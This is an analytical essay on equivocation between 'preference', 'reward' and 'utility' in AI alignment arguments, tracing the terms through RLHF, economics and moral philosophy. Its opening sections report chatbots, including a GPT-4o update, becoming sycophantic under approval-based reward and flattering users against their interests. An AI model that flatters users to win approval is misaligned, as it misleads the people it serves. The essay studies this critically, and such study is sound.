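# Equivocation between preference, reward and utility in alignment arguments

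## What equivocation is and how to test for it

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) roughly defines AI alignment as the technical project of making AI systems dependably follow the values of one person or of many. The field borrows "preference" and "utility" from economics and moral philosophy, and "reward" from psychology by way of machine learning. None of these words had a single settled meaning before alignment researchers adopted it. This is usually harmless, but if an argument needs a word to keep one meaning from premises to conclusion and the meaning shifts, the conclusion can look proved when it isn't.

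Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she was right to cut off a friend, and it shows her two replies. The first assures her that she did what she had to do. The second points out, accurately, that by her own account she broke a promise first. She clicks on the flattering one. People would ordinarily describe this by writing "the user preferred the first reply", which could mean any of four things. It could mean that she picked that reply, that she judges it better all things considered, that it was better for her well-being (how well her life goes for her), or that a row in a dataset lists it as the winner. A company may use that row, called a comparison label, to train its next chatbot.

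### How a click enters training

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, and repeating this step produces sentences. During training, a program measures the network's outputs against some standard and adjusts the settings so that later outputs meet it better. The first standard is a huge body of existing text, which the network learns to continue. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant.

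A policy is the rule that selects an action or output in each situation. For a chatbot, the policy is the trained network. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and scoring. In OpenAI's version, described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating is the reward signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rating comes from a reward model, a second network that developers fit to comparison labels.

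That document exists because an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable and flattering. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A thumbs-up records a user's approval at one moment, and OpenAI used it as a reward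 to train the model without measuring whether users were better off.

### Where the four readings come apart

A choice need not express a judgment of quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one built to affirm the user, one to stay neutral and one to push back. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming chatbot. They were no more likely than the others to say that their pick gave the most useful advice, but they tended to say that it understood them best. These people did prefer to keep talking to the affirming chatbot, but treating that preference as a judgment of its advice is equivocation.

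What people judge to be good can also differ from what benefits them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found across three experiments with 2,405 participants that people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and put more trust in the models that gave them. But after a live chat about a conflict from their own lives, participants with the sycophantic model felt roughly 25% more in the right than the comparison group and were roughly 10% less willing to make amends. This doesn't establish that they were worse off, since a person can be unapologetic and live well.

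Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to measuring benefit in a three-week study of 1,364 people. Those with the affirming chatbot reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But they also felt better after each conversation, and the researchers found no difference in affective well-being. The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from a measure the researchers had registered as exploratory, so it is thin evidence of harm, but the 54.6% figure doesn't measure benefit or harm at all.

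What people say they want in general is another imperfect guide. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, begin from an international survey in which respondents named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. They then gave participants one of four versions of the same chatbot. The version with instructions to put accuracy first scored 81.9% on a test of truthfulness while a simulated user pushed wrong answers, against 59.6% for the unmodified version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. Participants nonetheless rated the accurate version lower on respect and satisfaction than all three others. (The survey respondents and the participants were different people, so the study doesn't catch anyone contradicting themselves.)

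Users don't always prefer flattery, though. Neither of Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions earned higher ratings than the unmodified one, and participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) slightly disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the baseline. Ordinary chatbots may already agree with users about as much as users like.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from one widely used dataset and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response annotators had labelled as preferred. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compared three datasets that all record a "preferred" response,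 but the label records a different kind of choice in each. In one, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply while imagining that they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to an open platform voted between replies that usually came from two different models. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies for a project on diverse values.

The results differ accordingly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at comparisons where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. They took the share in which the preferred response was more validating than its rival and subtracted the share in which it was less validating. The result was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in their conversations as well as their instructions, so we can't attribute the gap to the instructions alone. But it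 is a good reason not to assume that a column labelled "preferred" always records the same mental state.

### Equivocation, shorthand and open assumptions

Equivocation is the use of a word in two senses within one argument, so that the argument looks valid but is not. (An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Fallacies* gives a stock example, which is roughly that death is the end of life, and the end of life is happiness, so death is happiness. Each premise is plausible alone, but "end" means the stopping point in the first and the purpose in the second. If each meaning is given its own word, the conclusion no longer follows from the premises.

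An ambiguous word does not by itself make an argument faulty. Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, imagines a biology teacher who argues that bats are mammals, that bats fly, and that some mammals therefore fly. "Bat" can also mean a piece of sporting equipment, but the teacher means the animal both times and has good reasons for both premises. Much shorthand in AI research is similarly harmless. An engineer who writes that a model "prefers" short answers may mean only that it produces them more often. This causes no error if the engineer's conclusions are also only about how often the model produces them.

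An explicit assumption that two quantities coincide is different again. Much work in reinforcement learning takes the utility of a whole sequence of states and actions, ξ, to equal the sum of the rewards at each step:

$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here s is the state at step t, a is the action, and R is the reward for that pair. There is reason to doubt the equation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that step-by-step rewards can't easily express a preference that stretches over time, such as the desire to keep a promise, unless the description of each state already includes the relevant history. But because the assumption is explicit, a critic can challenge it and a defender can limit its scope. An equivocation relies on the same assumption without stating it.

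### Arbital's attempt to fix the vocabulary

Alignment researchers know that these words are slippery, and some have tried to legislate. Arbital's *Linguistic conventions in value alignment*, a page on a reference site for alignment theory, separates five things that people may have in mind when they talk about what an AI or its makers want:

- A: what the programmers said they wanted to achieve;
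- B: what they meant, that is, the criterion they would use to rate outcomes if they could look at them;
- C: what they should want;
- D: the preferences that the AI itself explicitly represents, if it has any;
- E: whatever running the AI tends to bring about in the world.

The vocabulary was meant to keep the five distinct even if some of them turn out to be the same thing. "Value" refers to C. "Desire" refers to A or B, and applies to human-style wanting. "Preference" refers to B or D, for both humans and AIs, and explicitly excludes what an agent's behaviour tends to optimise. "Utility" refers to D or E, and means decision utility, a number that represents an agent's preferences among options, including gambles. It does not imply approval. For an AI that maximises paperclips, one outcome has higher utility than another if and only if it contains more paperclips. "Goal" and "want" remain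 available for general use.

The rule for "utility" blocks the bad inference from "this outcome has the highest utility" to "this outcome is good". But since the word may stand for D or for E, a writer can still move from a pattern in what a system brings about to a preference represented inside it without breaking the convention. The rule for "preference" conflicts with economics, where a revealed preference is a ranking inferred from what someone chooses, with no claim about what goes on in the mind. The list also omits a row in a training dataset, which is now one of the most common things AI researchers call a preference.

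The wider field did not adopt a single usage either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) note that a "preference" may be a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgment. They find that "reward" is used even less consistently, since researchers use it for the intrinsic desirability of a state, a biological signal that promotes learning, the instrumental value of a state, and a way to mark out goals.

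### The test

A charge of equivocation is easy to make. In *The Fallacy of Equivocation*, Mac Neil (1993) argues that critics should reject an argument on this ground only if, among other conditions, the shift in meaning is not open to serious debate. Mac Neil's hard case is the argument that killing innocent human beings is wrong, that a fetus is an innocent human being, and that killing a fetus is therefore wrong. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren objected that "human being" can mean a genetically human organism or a member of the moral community, and that the argument uses both senses. A defender can answer that whatever is genetically human belongs to the moral community. This improves the debate, because the two sides are then arguing about a substantive claim. Such a claim is a bridging premise, which links two senses of a word and makes the argument valid if it is true.

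The test, then, begins by fixing one sense for each key word wherever it occurs. Where the author hasn't defined the word, the best clue is the reason offered for the premise in which it stands, because that reason will usually support the premise in one sense and not in another. Next, write the senses out and check whether the conclusion still follows. An equivocal argument will then look like this:

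1. *a* is F₁.
2. Whatever is F₂ is G.
3. So *a* is G.

This is invalid, but adding the bridging premise "whatever is F₁ is F₂" would make it valid. A weaker premise that covers only cases like *a* is often enough. The last step is to ask what supports the bridging premise.

Stoneham would instead describe equivocation as a failure of evidence, not logic, because a speaker who means F₁ throughout has a valid argument but lacks a reason to believe that whatever is F₁ is G. The two descriptions are equivalent in practice, since a well-supported bridge would supply the missing reason.

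Four verdicts are possible.

- The argument *survives as stated* if it is valid with the senses fixed, and the reasons for its premises still support them in those senses.
- It *survives with a supported bridge* if it needs an added premise and there are good grounds for that premise across the whole range of cases that the conclusion covers.
- It *survives only under stated conditions* if the bridge holds in some cases and not in others, or depends on assumptions that one can name. The conclusion then has to shrink to fit.
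- It *fails* if the bridge is false, or if nobody has given an adequate reason to believe it.

An argument that fails may still have a true conclusion. It just gives no reason to believe it.

The user with the two replies is a simple test case. The argument is that she preferred the flattering reply, people are better off with what they prefer, and so the flattering reply left her better off. The evidence for the first premise is a click, so "preferred" there means "chose". The second premise is most plausible for informed preference, which is what a person would prefer with full information and clear thinking. With these two meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow unless we add the premise that people choosing between chatbot replies pick what they would pick if they were informed and thinking clearly. For personal advice, the evidence is mostly against that premise. Ibrahim and colleagues'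 participants chose the affirming chatbot because it made them feel understood, and Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the replies that made them more convinced of their own view of a quarrel. The argument therefore fails as a general argument about advice. It might hold in this user's case if she had read the criticism, taken it in, and knowingly asked for an evening's comfort instead, because the added premise would then be much more plausible.

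## Preference and utility in economics

Many nineteenth-century economists would have seen little wrong with the argument that the chatbot user was better off because she got the reply she preferred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they largely agreed that people decide by seeking pleasure. "Utility" meant the amount of pleasure an option yields, and preferring one option to another just meant getting more utility from it. For anyone who also thought that pleasure makes a life go well, a preference was a sign of benefit. Economists have since changed the meaning of "utility" twice.

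### From pleasure to ranking

The first change began when the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure. He concluded that social scientists should make only ordinal comparisons, which show whether a person ranks one option above another but not by how much. This reversed the relation between preference and utility. On the older view, a person prefers tea to coffee because tea gives her more utility, whereas on Pareto's view, tea gets the higher utility number because she prefers it.

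In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen argued that economists should drop cardinal utility, meaning any utility whose numbers convey more than a ranking. Their theory kept some psychology, since it treated people as acting purposefully and preferences as mental evaluations rather than labels that economists attach to behaviour.

Ordinal utility is an index of a ranking. Writing x ≻ y for "the agent prefers x to y", a function u represents the agent's preferences when

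$$u(x) > u(y) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x \succ y$$

If a tenant ranks a flat with a garden above one with a balcony, and both above a basement, then the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences. So do 1,000, 2 and −5, because only the order of the numbers matters. A ranking can be represented this way only if it is complete (for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then she ranks x at least as high as z). For a finite list of options, these two conditions are also sufficient.

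Actual people don't quite meet these conditions. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next. By transitivity she would then be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she plainly isn't. Many economists therefore defend transitivity as a standard of rationality rather than a description of behaviour, often by arguing that someone with circular preferences would pay for an endless series of trades.

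### Revealed preference and the weak axiom

Paul Samuelson went further in 1938 and proposed starting again by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Pareto, Hicks and Allen had explained choices by preferences, which nobody can observe. Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson wanted to derive the same predictions about demand from observable choices alone.

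The basic requirement, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a person who chooses x when she could have had y never chooses y when she could have had x. Take a shopper who spends $10 a week on apples and bread. In the first week an apple costs $1 and a loaf $2, and she buys two apples and four loaves. She could have had four apples and two loaves for $8, so she has revealed a preference for the basket with more bread. In the second week the prices swap. She now buys four apples and two loaves, again for $10, although the first week's basket would have cost only $8. She has chosen each basket over the other, which violates the axiom. If she bought her favourite affordable basket each week, her ranking of the baskets must have changed.

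Samuelson's restrictions on choice weren't enough to recover the whole of ordinal utility theory. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that further restrictions close the gap, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of purchases. The programme was meant to eliminate utility from economics, and it ended up producing better tools for calculating it. But a utility function of this kind summarises a person's choices, and economists use it to predict what that person will choose in situations they haven't observed.

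Beck separates this research programme from two philosophical theses that share its name. One is that economists should use only choices as evidence. The other is that a preference, in economics, is just a pattern in choices. An economist can use Afriat's method without believing either thesis.

### What a choice leaves open

In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) argues that the new definitions hid an old assumption about human selfishness. If you choose x over y, the theorist says you have revealed a preference for x, and your personal utility is just a number that represents this preference. As long as you are consistent, you will "appear to be maximizing your own utility", whether you are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. The claim is harmless if "your own utility" means only an index of your choices, but a reader who takes the phrase to mean your own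 interests will read it as a claim about selfishness, which the definitions don't support.

Sen had argued in a 1973 article that this approach presumes too little, because choices are not the only source of information about what people prefer or how well they are doing (one can also ask them). He argued that it also presumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one. His main example of another consideration is commitment, a person's readiness to choose something she believes will leave her worse off than an available alternative.

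In *Rational Fools*, two boys find a large apple and a small one, and the first boy invites the second to choose. The second takes the large apple, and the first complains that this is unfair. When asked which he would have taken, the first boy says the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because the small one is what he got. This reply equivocates between what the first boy would choose and what he would be content to receive, since he would have chosen the small apple out of fairness or good manners.

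Later in the essay, Sen objects that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise what he thinks should be done, and describe what he actually does. Sen writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He instead lets a person have several rankings, such as one by personal welfare and one by moral principle, and a ranking of those rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) points out that this is an attempt to express commitment formally, as a second-order preference.

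Good manners can also lead someone to violate the weak axiom. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* repeats Sen's example of a guest who is offered a fruit bowl with one apple left. She takes nothing, because taking the last apple would be rude, but she would have taken one if there had been two. Adding a second apple therefore reverses her choice between an apple and nothing. Her choices are consistent if we treat taking the last apple as a different option from taking one of two. But to know that this is the right description, we need to know something about what she cares about, which we were supposed to learn from her choices.

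### Evaluations or patterns of choice?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman agrees with Sen that preference is neither advantage nor choice, but thinks economists need only one concept of it. In *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, Hausman (2012) rejects both definitions that Sen found in economics. He instead defines a preference as a ranking of options in terms of everything the agent finds relevant, a view he restates and defends in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2023). The ranking is subjective because it depends on how the agent understands the options. It is total because it covers everything that matters to her choice except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do.

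Hausman's best argument rests on what economists assume about preferences. Besides completeness and transitivity, they assume that preferences are fairly stable, don't depend on context, and determine choice once we know which options the agent believes she has. If preferences left out moral commitments, the last assumption would be false whenever a commitment changed what someone chose. So preferences must already include commitments. On this account the polite boy does prefer, all things considered, to take the small apple himself, but his preferring it doesn't make it good for him. Hausman's own example is Abigail, who prefers that the Republicans win back the Senate although she rightly believes that the result won't affect her interests.

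This account conflicts with revealed preference theory, to which Hausman has three main objections. First, choices depend on beliefs. In an example Hausman takes from the philosopher Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony would rather be at Pizza Vesuvio, which he wrongly believes is closed. They behave the same way but have different preferences. Second, people have preferences among things they can't choose. A voter's ranking of possible winners explains her vote, but she doesn't get to pick the winner. Third, if preferring x just means choosing it, then "David chose x because he preferred it" explains nothing.

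*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) responds to the first objection by conceding that economists need to know what people believe, but only to describe the options correctly. Tony was choosing from a list that didn't include Pizza Vesuvio, and his preference can still consist in what he chooses from that list. This "limited mentalism" lets economists ignore motives. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) explains that this is attractive because people choose in very different ways, including by habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty and after careful calculation. A theory that doesn't specify how people choose can cover all of these, and researchers have even applied it to rats and pigeons.

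Hausman has two replies. First, if Tony and Vincent chose from different lists, they made different choices, and an observer can no longer tell from their behaviour what they chose. Second, Thoma defines a preference for a over b by what the agent does *or would* choose. Actual choices aren't enough, since someone who has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast may well prefer toast. But a hypothetical choice is only a prediction, and it relies on her present disposition to choose toast if she believed that both were available. Hausman considers that disposition a mental preference.

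Beck makes the same objection to Thoma's rule for describing options, which is to include any feature that would change the agent's choice if she believed it was present. Beck argues that these are exactly the features the agent's motives respond to, so the rule implicitly reintroduces motives. This seems right as an objection to anyone who hopes to work from choices alone. It is less damaging to Thoma's wish to leave psychology aside, because an economist could discover by experiment that a guest treats the last apple differently without knowing whether the reason is kindness or fear of gossip.

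Thoma's other argument uses the demand for careful description against Hausman. Suppose someone drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. We would ordinarily explain her choices by simple desires for coffee and for calm. A consistent economic model needs much more detailed options, such as coffee on a morning with no meeting, with enough milk in the house, and with nobody around to impress. Thoma doubts that people usually evaluate anything so specific. If they don't, they lack the mental states that Hausman attributes to them.

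Hausman accepts that nobody has a complete and context-free ranking of such options, but says that assuming one is a harmless idealisation when the neglected details don't matter. Observed choices are no more detailed than ordinary desires. They show only that someone chose coffee one day and tea the next, and an economist who relies on this record will be surprised when a sore throat leads that person to choose tea on a quiet morning. The behavioural reading therefore has the same problem, though this doesn't show that detailed evaluations exist.

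Erik Angner (2018) argues in *What Preferences Really Are* that preferences in economics need no explicit definition of the kind Hausman wants, and that Hausman has supplied one useful model of the theory. Angner also thinks that Hausman's account demands too much of the mind, because a ranking that satisfies the axioms would have to result from weighing every consideration, and cognitive science gives good reason to think that people don't do this. Hausman replies that "total" means "not partial" rather than "careful", so a total ranking can rest on a whim and can collapse on reflection. Angner also observes that leading post-war economists refused to say anything about what lies behind preferences. Hausman answers that these economists misdescribed their own practice.

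Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, take a position between the two camps, holding that preferences are real but unobservable, like electrons. On the functionalist version of this view, a preference is any inner state that plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. Beck points out that an economist can then leave the psychology unspecified, as Thoma wants, and still use preferences to explain choices. Guala argued that preferences, understood as dispositions that depend on beliefs, can belong to committees, animals and robots. Hausman now accepts this and limits the evaluative account to human beings.

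The concession matters for arguments that apply economic results to machines, because a robot that has preferences in Guala's sense doesn't necessarily judge anything to be better than anything else. Neither side of the dispute equates preference with well-being. Thoma treats a preference as a fact about choice, and Hausman allows that it may come from duty, error or whim.

### Utility from gambles

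We can't predict from an ordinal index what a person will do when she faces risk. Whether she gives up a pleasant weekend for a chance at a splendid holiday depends on how strongly she prefers the holiday. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to measure strength of preference from the gambles a person would accept.

A lottery, in this theory, assigns probabilities to a finite list of outcomes, and a certain outcome is a lottery with one entry. Write pL + (1−p)N for a gamble that yields lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. Write ≽ for "the agent ranks at least as high as". In the usual modern statement there are four axioms:

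- *Completeness*: for any lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- *Transitivity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- *Continuity*: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and pL + (1−p)N.
- *Independence*: L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N, for every lottery N and every p above zero and up to one.

Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two the agent prefers. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

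Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u that gives each outcome a number such that

$$L \succcurlyeq M \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of outcome xᵢ under L and under M. Each sum is the expected utility of a lottery, the average of the utilities weighted by probability. The function is unique up to a positive linear rescaling, which means that another function v represents the same preferences in this way if and only if

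$$v(x) = a\,u(x) + b, \qquad a > 0$$

This is decision utility, the second change in the word's meaning. The numbers are cardinal again, but they come from preferences between gambles rather than from measuring pleasure.

Let A be a week by the sea, B a weekend in the mountains and C a week at home. Someone who likes them in that order is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. We are free to choose two numbers, so let u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Her indifference then fixes the third:

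$$u(B) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$$

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, and other scales represent the same preferences equally well. A utility of 0.7 for the weekend therefore does not mean that it would make her 70% as happy as the week by the sea.

| Scale | A: sea | B: mountains | C: home | B as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 70% |
| 10u + 20 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 90% |
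| 10u − 7 | 3 | 0 | −7 | 0% |

In every row, the gamble has the same expected utility as B. In the second row, for example, 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 27. The share in the last column changes with the scale, so it can't be a fact about her. But on every scale, B lies seven-tenths of the way from C to A. Similarly, 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, but a rise from 10 to 20 °C is as large as one from 20 to 30 °C.

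Even "seven-tenths of the way" isn't a measure of happiness. Suppose we could measure happiness directly, and the week by the sea would give her ten units, the weekend five and the week at home none. If she cared only about expected happiness, a 50% chance of the sea would match the weekend. But she may dislike risk and insist on 70%. Her utility for the weekend is then 0.7, although it would make her only half as happy as the week by the sea. To infer her happiness from her utility, we would need the bridging premise that she always chooses the gamble with the highest expected happiness, which the four axioms don't imply.

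### Acting as if, and being moved

The theorem proves that a suitable function exists, but it does not show that the agent uses that function to choose. One machine might store the numbers 1, 0.7 and 0, multiply them by the probabilities it is given, and pick the gamble with the highest total. Another might store a long list of pairs of gambles, with the one to choose marked in each pair. If the two machines always make the same choices, the same u represents them both. The second machine acts as if it were maximising u, but only in the first do stored values of u help produce the choices.

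The phrase "agents maximise utility" hides this difference. Hausman warns that it makes utility sound like a good that everyone pursues, when it means only that people choose the option they rank highest among those they believe are available. Someone who acts from duty and has never thought about utility still maximises it in this sense if her preferences satisfy the axioms.

We can still learn something about what produces an agent's choices from a utility function that fits many of them. Beck returns to the coffee drinker and supposes that we watch her only on days without meetings. A function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit everything we saw, but it would be false as a claim about the process behind her choices, because that process would lead to tea on the day of a meeting. A function that also predicts her choices in new situations therefore rules out many possible mechanisms,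 but those that remain may include some in which nothing represents utility. To conclude that an agent has a goal, in the sense of an outcome that it represents and acts to bring about, we need evidence about the mechanism as well as the choices.

Comparisons between people also need an extra assumption. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the only ticket to a concert. On Ann's scale, getting the ticket is worth 1 and going without is worth 0. On Ben's scale, the values are 0.6 and 0. The sum of their utilities is higher if Ann gets the ticket. But multiplying Ben's numbers by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, and the sum is then higher if he gets it, at 6 rather than 1. The theorem fixes each person's scale separately and provides no way to convert one to the other.

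One way to compare utilities between people is to set everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. This assumes that the difference between worst and best matters equally for everyone, whether they care intensely or hardly mind what happens. Another is to find an independent measure of how much each person gains or loses, which requires a theory of well-being. The economist John Harsanyi's theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but it doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

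## Preference and utility in moral philosophy

In moral philosophy, "utility" has traditionally concerned how well people's lives go. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, defined it as an object's tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", and treated these as the same thing. Broome (1991), in *Utility*, notes that this is a special case of the everyday meaning, usefulness. A warm coat has utility in Bentham's sense because it keeps somebody comfortable. The economist W. S. Jevons adopted Bentham's definition in the 1870s, but Broome reports that later economists applied the word to the person instead of the object, so that the coat wearer's "utility" came to mean her own good.

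Bentham and John Stuart Mill thought that a person's good consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Harsanyi rejected this in a 1977 essay, which Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He argued that someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend, and that someone working on a problem may want the solution more than the pleasure of finding it. He therefore replaced pleasure with preference, writing that the ultimate criterion for what is good or bad for someone "can only be his own wants and his own preferences". But his examples show only that people want things other than pleasure, not that they benefit from getting what they want.

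*Ethics out of Economics* (Broome, 1999) gives an exact statement of the view that a person's preferences determine what is good for her. On this view, a person is better off with one option than with another exactly when she prefers it, and it is better for her because she prefers it. "Better for" covers anything worth having, so kayaking can be better for her than climbing just because it thrills her more. The view has to include the claim about what makes an option better, because an excellent judge of her own interests might always prefer what was best for her even if her preferences did nothing to make it best.

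### One word for two numbers

In *Lessons from economics*, Broome repeats a complaint he first made in 1991, that economists use "utility" both for a person's good and for a number that represents her preferences. Economists need numbers that measure wellbeing when they add up utilities to judge a policy, but to predict what a shopper will buy, they need only numbers that rank her options by preference. Broome would reserve "utility" for the representation of preferences and call a person's good her "good" or "wellbeing".

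Gambles make the confusion worse, because decision utility has a scale and so looks like a measurement. Let w be a person's well-being and u her decision utility. Differences in u measure differences in w only if

$$u = a\,w + b, \qquad a > 0$$

Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have assumed it in 1738. It implies that one unit of well-being for certain is exactly as good for someone as an even chance of two units or none. This isn't obviously true, because the risk itself may be bad for her. If well-being is happiness, the holidaymaker who disliked risk and insisted on a 70% chance of the sea shows that the hypothesis can fail.

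The economist Kenneth Arrow made a similar point in 1951. If we squared someone's decision utilities and said that she maximises the expected square root of the new numbers, we would describe the same behaviour. Arrow concluded that the scale in the theorem is convenient but has nothing to do with welfare. If we used it to distribute income, the distribution would depend on "the tastes of individuals for gambling".

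Harsanyi clearly equivocated on "utility" when he wrote in 1975 that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is, "as its name shows", a utility function, and that its main task is to indicate how much importance someone attaches to her various goals. Broome objects that Harsanyi mistook economists' jargon for ordinary English, since nothing in the technical definition implies importance of a kind that matters to ethics.

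### Decision utility and experienced utility

Psychologists have tried to measure utility in something like Bentham's sense. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish decision utility, the weight of an outcome in a decision, from experienced utility, how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is. People can report experienced utility moment by moment or rate a whole episode afterwards. Memory is systematically inaccurate, and people who rely on it can prefer an option that is worse than another in some respects and better in none.

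In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues, 32 people put a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The other added 30 seconds to this, during which the water warmed to a slightly less painful 15 °C. When the researchers asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one, even though it involved more pain, apparently because it ended less badly and they remembered it as milder.

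If pain is bad for people, most of the participants preferred what was worse for them. A defender of the preference view can answer that the participants misjudged how much each trial had hurt, and might have chosen the shorter one if they had seen an accurate record.

### Hard cases for the preference view

Mistakes of this kind are common. Broome used to brush his teeth thoroughly twice a day because he believed this protected them, until his dentist hinted that he was wearing them out. If the dentist was right, Broome preferred what was worse for him.

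Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives an example of a problem that better information doesn't solve. You meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and you strongly want him to recover. You never see him again, and you forget about him. Years later, he recovers. If satisfying any of your preferences makes your life go better, his recovery has improved your life, which is hard to believe. We could count only preferences about your own life, which would exclude this one, but it isn't clear which preferences those are. A mother's wish that her adult children do well is arguably about her own life as well as theirs.

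Self-sacrifice causes a deeper problem. Suppose a woman gives a kidney to a colleague. She knows the risks and expects to be somewhat worse off, but all things considered she prefers to donate. If well-being consists in the satisfaction of such preferences, donating makes her better off, and she has sacrificed nothing. The philosopher Mark Overvold argued in 1980 that theories of this kind make voluntary self-sacrifice impossible. The difficulty arises because they use preference both to explain choice and to define well-being. Hausman's total rankings have to include duty and concern for others to explain what people choose, but a ranking that includes them doesn't measure how well the chooser's own life goes. We could count only her preferences about her own interests, but "her own interests" means nearly the same thing as "her well-being", which the theory was supposed to define.

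Preferences can also shrink to fit what is available. Jon Elster's essay *Sour grapes*, in Sen and Williams's collection, is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster argued that we shouldn't judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if a lack of options produced those wants. Sen and Williams add that someone under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to question it. If well-being depended only on satisfying wants, they would have been better off than their health suggests.

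Adaptation isn't always a distortion, though. Elster distinguished the fox's unnoticed change of taste from a deliberate effort to want what one can have. A painter who loses her sight and comes to love music may be living very well, so we can't dismiss a preference just because circumstances shaped it.

### Informed preferences

Many defenders of the preference view respond by correcting the preferences. Harsanyi's 1977 essay distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which she shows in her behaviour, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a psychological test, on which a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

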